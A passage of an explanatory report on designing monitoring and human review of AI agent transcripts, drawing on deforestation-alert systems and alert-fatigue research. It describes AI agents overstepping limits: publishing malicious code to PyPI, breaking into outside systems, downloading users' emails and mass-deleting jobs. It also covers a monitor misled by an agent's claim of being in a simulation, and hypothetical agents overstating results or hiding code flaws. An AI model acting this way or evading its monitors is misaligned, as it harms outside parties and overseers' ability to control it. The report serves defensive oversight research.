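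The Amazon comparison shows that errors can overlap even between very different sensors. GLAD-S2 missed 67 of the cleared points and RADD missed 35. They had 15 misses in common, when about five would be expected if the misses were unrelated. In the smallest clearings, however, they shared 12 misses, close to the 11 expected by chance. Much of the overlap may therefore be because small clearings are hard for both systems to detect. Two otherwise unrelated monitors may likewise both miss subtle sabotage because it is hard to detect.

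A developer can measure this overlap by running both monitors on the same labelled transcripts and counting the errors they share. Each monitor's recall and false-positive rate are not enough to predict how well the pair will work.

### The incident that offline monitors would have missed

Anthropic found a serious shared error when it tested its monitors on three of the break-ins by its models. In one break-in, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a simulated hacking exercise that had accidentally been left connected to the internet. The model published malicious code on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

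Anthropic's offline monitor, which used Claude Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. The agent, Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning and gave the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

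Removing the reasoning is not a general solution, because reasoning can also help a monitor catch an incident. In another incident, an internal research model broke into outside systems, then identified them as real and wrote about the harm. The offline monitor would have caught this, but probably only because of what the model wrote, since the actions and results alone did not trigger it.

This is a good argument for running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and flagging a transcript if either run flags it. That would have caught both incidents, but the run without the reasoning may raise more false alarms about legitimate work.

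The classifier that checks actions in the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding tool also complemented the offline monitor. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's. In the third incident, involving Claude Opus 4.7, it would have blocked 55%, and the offline monitor flagged about half. Acting on a flag from either one would have caught all three incidents, while requiring both to flag would have caught only the third. But Anthropic does not use this classifier in cybersecurity evaluations because it flags too much there.

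### Using a model from the same family

Anthropic and OpenAI both use their own models to monitor their agents. The main reason to do so is that a weaker model may fail to interpret what a very capable agent is doing. Using their own models also avoids sending confidential transcripts to another company.

The main objection is that models with similar training may have similar blind spots. A model trying to hide its aims might also decline to report another copy of itself. In that case, agreement between the agent's account and the monitor's verdict would be very weak evidence.

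The Mythos 5 incident offers some evidence that the monitor and the agent shared a blind spot. Anthropic put several of its models in the agent's place, just before key steps in the transcripts, and asked them whether the systems were real. In the Mythos 5 and research-model transcripts, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were the least likely to say yes, at roughly 0% to 22%. The newer Mythos 5.1 said yes about 65% and 79% of the time. The monitor that missed the incident ran on Opus 4.8, so a different Claude model might have done better. This evidence is only suggestive, because answering a question in the middle of a task differs from monitoring.

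Evidence also suggests that the model family matters less than what the monitor reads. The same Opus 4.8 monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions once Anthropic removed the reasoning. It also flagged about half the actions of Opus 4.7, a close relative. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual tool results without the earlier context were much more likely than the original agent to interpret the results as signs of a real system.

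A developer with two monitors should therefore give them different evidence as well as run them on different models. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outside researchers can test whether another company's model would have been less easily persuaded.

### The price of waiting

Gathering more evidence usually takes time. *Timeliness in forest change monitoring* (Bullock, Healey and colleagues, 2022) cites a test of RADD's method in which precision rose from 8.8% to 93.3% as the mean delay grew from 12 to 39 days. Illegal loggers may finish within hours or days, so an alert that takes 39 days can come too late to stop them.

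Bullock and colleagues divide the delay into the time until a satellite observes the change, the time until the image is ready to use, and the time the algorithm needs to decide. The system's designers have most control over the last. In Madagascar, the researchers tested several settings and scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When they counted whole clearings, a version that required three observations levelled off at an F1 of 0.72 after 107 days, and a stricter version that required six levelled off at 0.84 after 178 days. Waiting longer did not always improve accuracy, since another strict version, which used monthly averages, reached only 0.79 after 218 days.

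They suggest that fast, inaccurate alerts are acceptable if someone will check them before acting, but that an automatic response needs more accurate ones. Publishing unconfirmed alerts, as RADD does, lets each user decide whether to use them or wait for confirmation.

A different kind of evidence can also shorten the wait for confirmation. *Beyond Alerts* (Rocha, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated systems confirm alerts almost entirely by checking whether the change persists in later images, which can take up to 150 days. DETER, whose analysts judge clearings by their shape, audits its alerts within ten days. Rocha and colleagues suggest that automated systems could use the pattern of nearby alerts to confirm each one sooner.

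Developers should measure an alert's delay up to the moment when someone could have acted on it. PEER's *New warning system detects forest disturbances in Europe almost in real time* reports that a new system has an average delay of 27 days and that a retrospective correction can reduce this to one day. The correction improves the record of when the trees fell, but nobody receives the warning any earlier.

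With AI agents, a delay of minutes can matter. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the agent found the real company at about action 1,816 of 2,074 and began downloading all its users' email addresses 25 actions later. Anthropic says the runs in its four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. If the agent worked at an even pace, those 25 actions would have taken between 7 and 25 minutes, which is less than the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for sending a serious case to a reviewer.

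Pausing the agent at the first flag and saving more drastic responses for confirmed cases can reduce the harm from waiting. If a monitor flagged 1% of sessions and paused each flagged session once for a two-minute second check, the average delay across all sessions would be only 1.2 seconds. The delay would be much longer if the monitor paused the same harmless session repeatedly, or if every pause had to wait for a person.

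## Deciding which alerts a person sees first

Confirmation removes many false alerts, but there can still be more left than people have time to investigate. Triage groups alerts that belong to the same event, ranks the events, and discards those that do not justify a person's time. Grouping should usually come first, because alerts that look trivial one at a time may look serious together.

### Grouping alerts into events

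A single clearing can set off hundreds of pixel alerts, but an inspector needs to hear about it only once. The simplest solution is to join neighbouring pixels into patches. Slagter, Reiche and colleagues (2023) did this in *Monitoring direct drivers of small-scale tropical forest disturbance in near real-time*, using RADD's high-confidence alerts from 2020 and 2021 in Suriname and parts of two Congo Basin countries. They counted about 133,000 patches, each with at least ten pixels, so grouping cut the number of items at least tenfold.

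Places to Watch, a service of Global Forest Watch, groups alerts on a larger scale to help journalists and activists find clearings worth investigating. *Places to Watch* (Weisse, Petersen and colleagues, 2017) describes the original version, which counted the alerts in each square of a fixed 10-kilometre grid. This was fast, but the grid lines could split an event. A cluster of 400 alerts centred on a corner where four squares meet would count as four groups of 100, and all four might rank too low to be selected.

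*Update log* (Berger and Carter, 2024) describes a new version that fixed this. It uses 5-kilometre squares that overlap by half, so any cluster up to 2.5 kilometres across falls entirely within at least one square. It also merges adjacent squares that contain alerts, which stops one large fire from taking up several places on the list.

Grouping transcript flags by time can cause the same problem. A team that counts flags per calendar day will split an incident that runs past midnight. Overlapping time windows would avoid this. Developers can also group flags by session, the task that several agents share, or the rule that triggered them.

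A group also needs a score. Suppose it contains ten flags, each with a 10% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is true is 65% if the flags are independent, but still only 10% if they all come from the same misunderstanding of the task. Adding up the scores would push a monitor's repeated mistakes to the top of the queue. It is safer to give the group the score of its highest-scoring flag, and to raise that score only when the flags are based on different evidence.

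Grouping can also hide a serious case. If a group contains 39 harmless flags and one serious one, a reviewer who opens a single flag at random will probably dismiss all 40. Showing the reviewer the flag that looks most harmful reduces this risk.

### How forest services rank clearings

Ranking alerts by size saves a lot of work. In the regions that Slagter and colleagues studied, an inspector who checked only patches of at least a hectare would have reviewed 11% to 22% of the alert list but covered half to two thirds of the disturbed area.

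But size can be a poor guide to importance. In 2018 Matt Finer of the Amazon Conservation Association and colleagues published a protocol in *Science* for turning alerts into action. According to Mongabay's *New study provides blueprint to translate satellite data into conservation action* (2018), the steps are to detect the loss quickly, decide which areas matter most, identify the cause, and inform people who can intervene. Finer and colleagues suggest prioritising groups of alerts by their size, density and shape, and by whether they overlap with an area of interest.

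Shape matters because a thin line of alerts often means a road. A road takes up little land, so a ranking by area would put it low on the list, even though it can lead to much more clearing. Finer's team used the protocol on a new road between the Peruvian towns of Yurimaguas and Jeberos. The alerts formed a line through a conservation priority site, and the regional government had promoted the road to encourage farming and livestock. The team sent its findings to a mailing list of more than 2,000 people, and a Peruvian legal organisation then analysed the legal issues.

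The original Places to Watch combined the amount of clearing with the importance of the forest. It gave each grid square a concern score:

concern = (P + S) / 2 + I

Here P is the share of the square inside any protected area, S is the share under strict protection, and I is the share covered by intact forest landscapes, which are large forests with no visible sign of major human alteration. The maximum concern score is 2. The software multiplied this score by the number of alerts from the past month. A square with 400 alerts that was entirely intact forest, with half of it protected but not strictly, would have a concern score of 1.25 and a total of 500. A square with 5,000 alerts but no protected land or intact forest would have a total of zero.

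The software picked the top ten squares in each of three regions, and staff chose about ten of the 30 to publicise. In a test in February 2017, they skipped places where small farms were expanding along an existing frontier, places that had burned months earlier, and squares next to ones already chosen. Weisse and colleagues concluded that human selection was necessary because some of the top squares would always be false alarms, natural losses or repeats.

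The 2024 version dropped the concern score and instead ranks places by the number of alerts that are both inside a protected area and in primary or intact forest. It no longer gives extra weight to strict protection because records of protection status were often missing or incomplete. A detailed score is useful only if someone can supply accurate values for it, which is also a reason to be cautious about elaborate scores for transcripts.

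Ranking by likely cause is harder. Slagter and colleagues trained a neural network to label each patch as small-scale farming, road building, selective logging, mining or something else. For law enforcement, they combined roads and logging into one category and set a threshold strict enough that 97.5% of the labels in that category were correct. At this precision, the network found 73.5% of the road and logging patches with a single radar image taken after the clearing, and 81.3% with a month of images.

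A police unit could reasonably accept the lower figure to get a month's head start. But the test used only high-confidence alerts, so the network may do worse on alerts that RADD has just opened. Knowing the cause of the clearing also doesn't tell you whether it was legal.

### From alert to enforcement in Brazil

MapBiomas, a Brazilian land-use mapping project, has people check alerts before they are used for enforcement. Its service MapBiomas Alerta collects alerts from several detection systems. According to MapBiomas, software first removes alerts that overlap with tree plantations, farmland or clearings it has already recorded. Trained analysts then check the rest against satellite images with a resolution of about three metres. They discard false alarms and record the cause, such as a tree harvest or a seasonal change in the vegetation.

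The analysts also use the finer images to refine the alerts, and choose one picture from before the clearing and one from after. MapBiomas likens the pair to the number-plate photo sent with a traffic fine. This step brings an alert closer to evidence, because systems with coarser images can detect a clearing but often cannot place it on a particular property.

MapBiomas' *Relatório Anual do Desmatamento no Brasil* (2026) counts 46,170 validated alerts in 2025, or almost 900 a week, down from 60,902 in 2024. About 96% of the 2025 alerts showed some sign of irregularity, such as the lack of a permit or an overlap with a protected area, so these signs are little help in deciding which clearings to investigate first.

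Ranking alerts from largest to smallest can even put a disproportionate number of apparently lawful clearings near the top. The 1,882 alerts with no sign of irregularity made up 4% of alerts but 11% of the cleared area. They averaged nearly 60 hectares each, about three times as much as the others.

MapBiomas also compares the cleared land with enforcement records, including fines and land-use embargoes. For 2019 to 2025, enforcement actions overlapped with 42% of the deforested area and clearing permits with 29%. At least one of the two overlapped with 65%. Enforcement actions overlapped with half of the area cleared without a permit.

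These are shares of area, not shares of alerts. If agencies concentrate on large clearings, the share of alerts that led to enforcement will be lower. An overlap also does not prove that the alert prompted the action.

In MapBiomas's report for 2019, only 5% of cleared land had either a permit or an enforcement action. The rise to 65% probably overstates how much faster agencies now respond, because the latest figure covers seven years of clearing and they have had years to deal with the oldest cases.

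Enforcement also varies widely between states. Enforcement actions overlapped with 82% of the area cleared without permits in Amazonas but only 10% in Maranhão, which had the largest deforested area of any state in 2025. Analysts applied the same checks in both states, but the outcome of an alert also depends on the agency that receives it, so better triage at MapBiomas probably could not close that gap by itself.

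### A ranking rule for transcripts

People who review transcripts also need to weigh several things at once. A useful rule is to rank each case by the harm that a minute of review can be expected to prevent:

value per minute = probability × harm × share that review can still change / review time

The first factor is the probability that the case is true. The second is a rough score for how much harm a true case would do. The third is the share of that harm that someone could still prevent or undo after reading the transcript.

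Suppose four flags are waiting, listed here from most to least probable:

| Case | Probability | Harm | Share review can change | Review time | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. An agent may have overstated its test results | 90% | 2 | 50% | 10 min | 0.09 |
| B. An agent may have wrongly deleted files that have no backup | 70% | 20 | 5% | 20 min | 0.035 |
| C. An agent that is still running may be collecting passwords | 30% | 50 | 80% | 15 min | 0.80 |
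| D. An agent may have hidden a flaw in code due for release | 20% | 100 | 90% | 40 min | 0.45 |

The rule puts C first, then D, A and B. With an hour available, a reviewer who follows it reads C and D and prevents an expected 30 points of harm. A reviewer who ranks alerts by probability reads A, B and C, has no time for D, and prevents an expected 13.6 points.

The reviewer who orders alerts by probability would still expect to find more true cases of misbehaviour, 1.9 against 0.5. A team that judged its triage by precision would therefore prefer the less useful order. The better order also gives reviewers more false alarms, which may affect their attention.

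Dividing by review time does not always give the best selection. If the reviewer has only 40 minutes, the rule starts with C, which leaves too little time for D. Reading C and A would prevent 12.9 points, while reading D alone would prevent 18. Choosing the best set of alerts for a fixed amount of time is a knapsack problem, named after packing the most valuable items into a bag of fixed size. For a long queue of short reviews, the simple rule usually comes close to the best answer.

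This rule needs calibrated scores, unlike ranking by suspicion alone, because it multiplies the monitor's probability by other numbers. If the true probability of D were 2% instead of 20%, its value would fall to 0.045 and it would rank below A. The harm scores are even less certain, so a team may be able to justify only a few broad levels, such as 1, 10 and 100.

The third factor changes quickly for agents that are still running. Once the agent in case C has used the passwords, a review can prevent much less, so the software should recalculate the order as time passes. The factor should also include future harm. Nobody can restore the files in case B, but a reviewer might discover that agents have permission to delete things they should not, and fixing that could prevent the next loss.

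### A test with a fixed review budget

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule of this form on 720 artificial answers built from public datasets on financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were correct, and half contained planted errors. The paper compared a queue ranked by the risk that an answer was wrong with one that also accounted for the error's severity and how easily someone could correct it. The budget allowed for reviewing 20% of the answers.

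| Measure (lower is better) | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers left unreviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers still uncorrected after review | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Severity-weighted share of wrong answers left unreviewed | 54.9% | 66.8% |

The near tie in the first row was almost inevitable. The review budget covered 144 answers and 360 were wrong, so even a perfect ranking would have left 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. Both queues consisted almost entirely of wrong answers, but about 43 of the errors in the risk queue were correctable under the study's rules, compared with about 102 in the other queue.

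The last row shows the drawback of the review-value queue, which favoured errors that were easy to fix. In this benchmark, those were mostly the less serious ones. In one run, the queue covered 93% of the wrong numbers but none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding, an error the researchers had rated twice as severe. A queue for transcripts could similarly put minor, easily reversed mistakes ahead of possible sabotage because the sabotage was harder to investigate.

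The result supports measuring more than the number of cases caught, but it is weak evidence that the rule would work well in practice. Park and colleagues set the severity and correctability scores by hand for each error type. They also decided by type which errors counted as correctable, so the advantage in the second row is partly built into the test. When they raised the components of the correctability scores by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. No human reviewers took part, and the main test assumed that every review took the same amount of time.

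The review-value ranking kept its advantage when wrong answers were less common. At a 5% error rate, the two queues left almost the same share of wrong answers unreviewed, but 55% of wrong answers stayed uncorrected with the review-value ranking, compared with 63% with the risk ranking. Serious misbehaviour by agents is probably much rarer than 5%.

### Matching cases to reviewers

A team must also decide who reads each case. Researchers study this as "learning to defer", or training a system to decide when to hand a case to a person. Park and colleagues cite Alves and colleagues (2024), whose method assigns a set of cases to several experts all at once, within a limit on each expert's workload.

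Assigning cases to reviewers together, rather than one at a time, can catch more real problems. Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each have time for one case. Ana recognises 90% of code sabotage and 80% of data leaks, while Ben recognises 40% of code sabotage and 75% of data leaks. If a possible leak arrives first and goes to Ana because she is better at recognising leaks, Ben gets the possible sabotage. If both cases are real, they will catch an average of 1.2 of the two. Swapping the cases raises the average to 1.65, even though Ben is slightly worse than Ana at recognising leaks.

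These percentages are hard to estimate. With few true cases, a team may have little idea who is better at recognising which kind of misbehaviour. It may have to assign cases by people's backgrounds, for instance sending infrastructure cases to engineers who run the computing clusters.

### What triage can hide

Anthropic's second stage probably dropped the two accidental mass deletions of cluster jobs because it emphasised high-risk pathways, a reasonable priority that can still hide a real problem. An accidental deletion fits none of the six pathways that Anthropic's April risk report concentrates on, which include sabotage of safety research, hidden weaknesses in code, and a model copying itself out of the company's control.

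The ranking rule above would have made the same mistake if its harm score counted only those six pathways. The deletions would have scored close to zero, however high the monitor's confidence that they had happened. The definition of harm therefore needs to include ordinary damage to people's work as well as the disasters the monitoring is meant to prevent.

Grouping flags might also have helped. One accidental deletion could be bad luck, but two suggest that the model is careless with a particular tool or has too much access to it. A filter that evaluates each flag separately will discard both before anyone notices the pattern.

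Such patterns would be easier to find if a team recorded why each flag was discarded, as MapBiomas does for its false alarms. The team could then count how many flags each filter removes and read a few from any category that suddenly grows.

### Severity tiers, quotas and random picks

Severity tiers give urgent cases their own queue. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor assigns each suspicious session a category and a severity level. A team can set a different deadline for each level. This is simpler than calculating a value for every case and easier to explain to the people on call.

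However, if reviewers always finish the top tier first, a month with many top-tier alerts could leave them no time for less severe cases. Tiers also rely on the monitor's severity ratings, so if a monitor had rated the mass deletions as minor, they would probably have gone unread as well.

Quotas keep one category from crowding out the others by reserving places for each. Places to Watch has used them from the start. In the 2017 test, the tenth-ranked square in Southeast Asia scored 1,347, while the tenth in Central Africa scored 352. In a single worldwide list, the lower-scoring African squares would have ranked below all of Southeast Asia's top ten.

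A regional quota can still be too broad. By 2024, South America had 20 places, but Brazil often filled nearly all of them, especially during large fires. Berger and Carter write that the new version reserves ten places for Brazil and ten for the rest of the continent.

A quota for destructive accidents would probably have brought Anthropic's deletions to someone's attention. But quotas may also lead reviewers to spend time on weak cases in a category with few alerts while stronger cases in other categories wait. Setting a minimum score for the reserved places, and giving unfilled places to other categories, limits this waste. Quotas also only cover categories that someone thought of in advance.

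Random picks do not require that foresight. A team that reads 50 transcripts a week might choose 35 by the ranking rule, reserve 10 for particular categories, and draw 5 at random from the flags that triage discarded. It would give up only the 15 lowest-ranked of its usual 50. The random picks can also help estimate how many true cases triage discards.

Reviewing five discarded flags a week will probably reveal a common blind spot within a year. If 1% of the discarded flags were destructive accidents, the team would have a 5% chance of finding at least one in a given week, 48% over 13 weeks and 93% over a year. If only 0.1% were, the chance over a year would be 23%.

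## How reviewers perform when alerts are many and true cases few

Filters and triage determine which flags people read, but a reviewer can still look at a true case and dismiss it. People often blame "alert fatigue", a term that covers at least three effects. After many false alarms, people may respond more slowly or less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. When true cases are rare, people miss a larger share of them, which is the prevalence effect. People may also trust a monitor's verdict or summary so much that they don't check it. A remedy for one effect can worsen another: a more accurate monitor raises fewer false alarms, but its reviewers may be more likely to believe it when it is wrong.

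### What false alarms do to the people who check them

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, ran the kind of experiment on security alarms that Axelsson had lacked. At the University of North Carolina Wilmington, 52 volunteers each played a junior analyst and judged 50 alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. One group saw 25 real and 25 false alarms, while the other saw seven real and 43 false.

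The group with more false alarms took a median of 18.8 minutes, compared with 13.4 for the other group, but did not miss significantly more attacks. Its median recall was higher (86% against 83%), although its mean recall was lower (69% against 78%). With only seven real alarms per person, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate drop in recall.

The largest difference was in precision. A median of 33% of the alarms this group escalated were real, compared with 80% in the other group. Layman and Roden treat this as a decline in the analysts' performance, but the base rate alone could account for it. On average, volunteers in the evenly split group caught 78% of the real alarms, and 80% of their escalations were correct, so they must have escalated about 20% of the false alarms. With the same error rates, seven real alarms and 43 false ones would give a precision of about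 39%.

Layman and Roden review earlier experiments that found a clearer cry-wolf effect. When experimenters told operators that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, the operators acted on it at roughly matching rates. Operators who had no good way to check an alarm tended to obey every one or ignore every one. Transcript reviewers can check a flag against the record, so the login experiment is probably closer to their situation. But it lasted less than an hour, and its volunteers had not spent months dealing with false alarms.

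For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, the teams that watch organisations' networks for attacks. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often raised false alarms. One interviewee put the share of false alarms at 99% and added, "but we still have to look at them."

Many of these alarms were benign triggers, meaning that the software had correctly detected a pattern but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack that uses the same words. Some analysts escalated too many alarms when they were uncertain, because they feared missing an attack. Others may stop responding. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, where one security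 team forwarded an alarm about the malware to a second team, which took no action. They suggest that scepticism about the tool may have played a part.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which draws on work by Wickens and Dixon (2007), estimates that people do better without an aid once its reliability falls below about 75%, and warns that they may keep relying on it anyway. Reliability here is the share of all the aid's judgments that are correct, not the share of its flags that are correct. A reliability of 75% corresponds to an unbiased detector that catches 75% of true cases and wrongly flags 25% of the rest. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.99% reliable, so the estimate is little help in setting a threshold for rare misbehaviour.

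### Missing cases because they are rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people can miss far more targets in a search when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the displays and 30% when they appeared in only 1%.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a similar gap among experts. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%.

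The 15 cancers missed in normal work were detectable. In the later session, all six readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. How rare cancer was is not the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists knew in the later session that they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

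If transcript reviewers also caught 70% of true cases, instead of the 90% assumed earlier for the last stage of Anthropic's process, overall recall in that example would fall from 63% to 49%. Nobody has measured what share of true cases transcript reviewers catch.

Reviewers are affected by how rare true cases are in their own queue. If half of a monitor's flags are true, its reviewers are in the easier condition of these experiments, even if misbehaviour is extremely rare in the traffic. But a particular kind of misbehaviour can still be rare in that queue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Their detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees overstated results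 every day might likewise be poor at noticing rare cases of sabotage.

People seem to demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals were no less affected than novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average effect may be too high.

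The same analysis found a stronger shift when people received feedback on whether each decision was right. Transcript reviewers seldom get such feedback. In some classification tasks without it, people instead widened their definition of a target as true examples became scarcer. Reviewers who see few true cases might therefore become too strict or too lenient.

Not every study finds more misses when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, largely removed the effect by letting people correct hasty answers. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses on a fairly easy task, even among novices. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that letting people correct answers did not help in harder searches, so it may not help reviewers with the hard task of finding one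 harmful action in a long transcript.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes screening, where the image stays in view until the reader moves on, from older vigilance experiments with fleeting signals. A transcript also stays available, but it takes much longer to read than a mammogram, which leaves more time for attention to drift. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributed most misses of rare targets in a 60-person experiment to such lapses.

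### Trusting the monitor too much

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) separates two ways of relying too heavily on an aid. Automation bias means following wrong advice, and complacency means failing to notice that advice is missing. A transcript summary can lead to both, by describing a harmful action as routine or by leaving it out. A reader can discover the first mistake by checking the passage described, but has no particular passage to check when the action is left out.

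Reviewers who have the full record may still not check it carefully. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. When given a long list of steps and short summaries, they missed small but consequential errors. With a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence could do harm if it leads reviewers to stop reading too soon.

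People who approve an agent's actions as it works can also let through many that they shouldn't. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve actions through prompts let through 96 of the 238 that went beyond the task, or 40%. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the check when short of time. These users wanted the agent to finish their work, so they had a reason to approve its actions that a separate reviewer doesn't have.

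Other experiments found that people trust good aids too little. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with a fairly accurate aid that also showed its level of certainty. They performed poorly and used the aid much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's judgments. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids that were 85% and 96% reliable improved people's judgments, but they note that recent studies found aided performance well below the best possible.

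Both findings can be true because the tasks differ. In a simple detection task, forming an independent opinion takes little effort, so people may give their own view too much weight. Checking a summary against hours of agent activity takes much more effort than accepting it. For long transcripts, too much trust therefore seems a greater danger than too little, though none of these experiments compared the two directly.

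### How a lower threshold can catch fewer cases

If a reviewer becomes less reliable as the queue grows, sending more flags can reduce the number of true cases found. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, in which Turan tested a guard on 125 labelled actions by a coding agent, models this possibility. The simulated reviewer judges the first C actions perfectly. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further action, to a minimum of 20%:

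reliability at review n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)), for n greater than C

Turan varied the guard's threshold and counted every dangerous action that got through, whether the guard had allowed it or the tired reviewer had approved it.

| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
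|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No person reviewed these actions, so the fatigue is modelled. Turan acknowledges that a best share below 100% follows directly from the assumed decline. In the model, a fresh reviewer is perfect, which overstates performance, and reviewers do not recover after a break, which understates it. A real team cannot use the model to find its own limit.

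The formula is still useful for seeing how the loss arises. Suppose that a day's traffic contains ten true cases and that one reviewer, with C set at 25, reads every flag in the order it arrives. If the true cases are spread evenly through the queue, lower thresholds might give these averages:

| Flags | True cases among them | Precision | Reviewer's average recall | True cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
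| 25 | 6 | 24% | 100% | 6.0 |
| 50 | 8 | 16% | 87% | 7.0 |
| 100 | 9 | 9% | 56% | 5.0 |
| 200 | 9.5 | 4.8% | 38% | 3.6 |

Going from 50 flags to 200 adds 1.5 true cases to the queue, but the reviewer catches 3.4 fewer true cases. The drop could be larger because precision also falls, and reviewers tend to miss more true cases when they are rare. The formula leaves out this prevalence effect.

The order in which reviewers read flags matters as much as the threshold. If the reviewer took the 200 flags from highest to lowest score, the top 50 would yield about 7.5 true cases and the other 150 only about 0.3. A low threshold does the most harm when reviewers read flags in the order they arrive or rush equally through all of them.

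### Disagreement about what counts as misbehaviour

Two reviewers may also see all the evidence and judge it differently. Turan asked a language model to label the 125 actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and would have stopped the other 38, while the cautious one called only 45 safe and would have stopped 80.

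These reviewers were simulated and judged mostly hard cases, so people reading ordinary flags might agree more often. But the result shows why a reviewer's recall is hard to interpret. If one person sets the correct answers, a colleague who tolerates more risk will appear to miss cases that they noticed but considered acceptable.

Security teams have the same difficulty with benign triggers. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that customers may call an alarm a false positive simply because they already know about the activity. A team reviewing transcripts could record separately whether the action happened, whether anyone had authorised it, and how much harm it could do. If two reviewers agree that an agent deleted a directory but disagree about whether it had permission, they need a clearer rule, but a reviewer who never noticed the deletion needs a different remedy.

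### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Limiting how many flags each person reads is the obvious response to overload, but the support for it comes mainly from models like Turan's. Limiting hours is probably better than limiting flags, because each flag takes longer to review in a harder queue. In the login experiment, volunteers spent an average of 21.4 seconds on each alarm when most were false and 15.6 seconds when half were. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes two sensible but untested suggestions: rotating people between tasks, and giving oversight to people who do not benefit from approving the work.

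Seeded cases have better experimental support. Besides helping teams measure whether a monitor works, they can make reviewers more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among many Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, and told students afterwards whether they had found it, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later version with two possible targets, recall rose from 68% to 76%.

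The seeds helped only with targets like themselves. When every seed contained the same letter, students became no better at finding the other one. Seeding a queue with deleted files might therefore not help reviewers detect hidden flaws in code. Becker and colleagues conclude that the seeds worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit. Feedback on ordinary cases could even backfire, since most of it would confirm that nothing was wrong.

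Seeds also take up reviewing time. At the ratio in that experiment, about eight of the 50 transcripts a team reads in a week would be seeds.

Having a second person read every case halves the number of cases a team can cover. The gain may be small, since earlier research cited by Chen and Howe found that when one person misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on whether double reading reduces the prevalence effect as mixed.

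Chen and Howe compared the two remedies directly, using students' searches as a stand-in for breast screening. Either two people read each image and a third settled disagreements, or one person read each image in a queue where seeds had raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With realistic targets, seeding led to more detections and more false alarms, while readers' ability to tell images with targets from those without stayed about the same. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. Seeding could still be worthwhile for transcripts, because a false escalation takes some staff time but does not send a healthy patient for further tests.

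Hiding the monitor's score until the reviewer has recorded a verdict should reduce automation bias, but none of these studies tested this on transcripts. Hiding the score permanently would waste useful information, which people already tend to underuse. Even with the score hidden, the reviewer will know that the monitor flagged the case unless the queue includes some unflagged transcripts.

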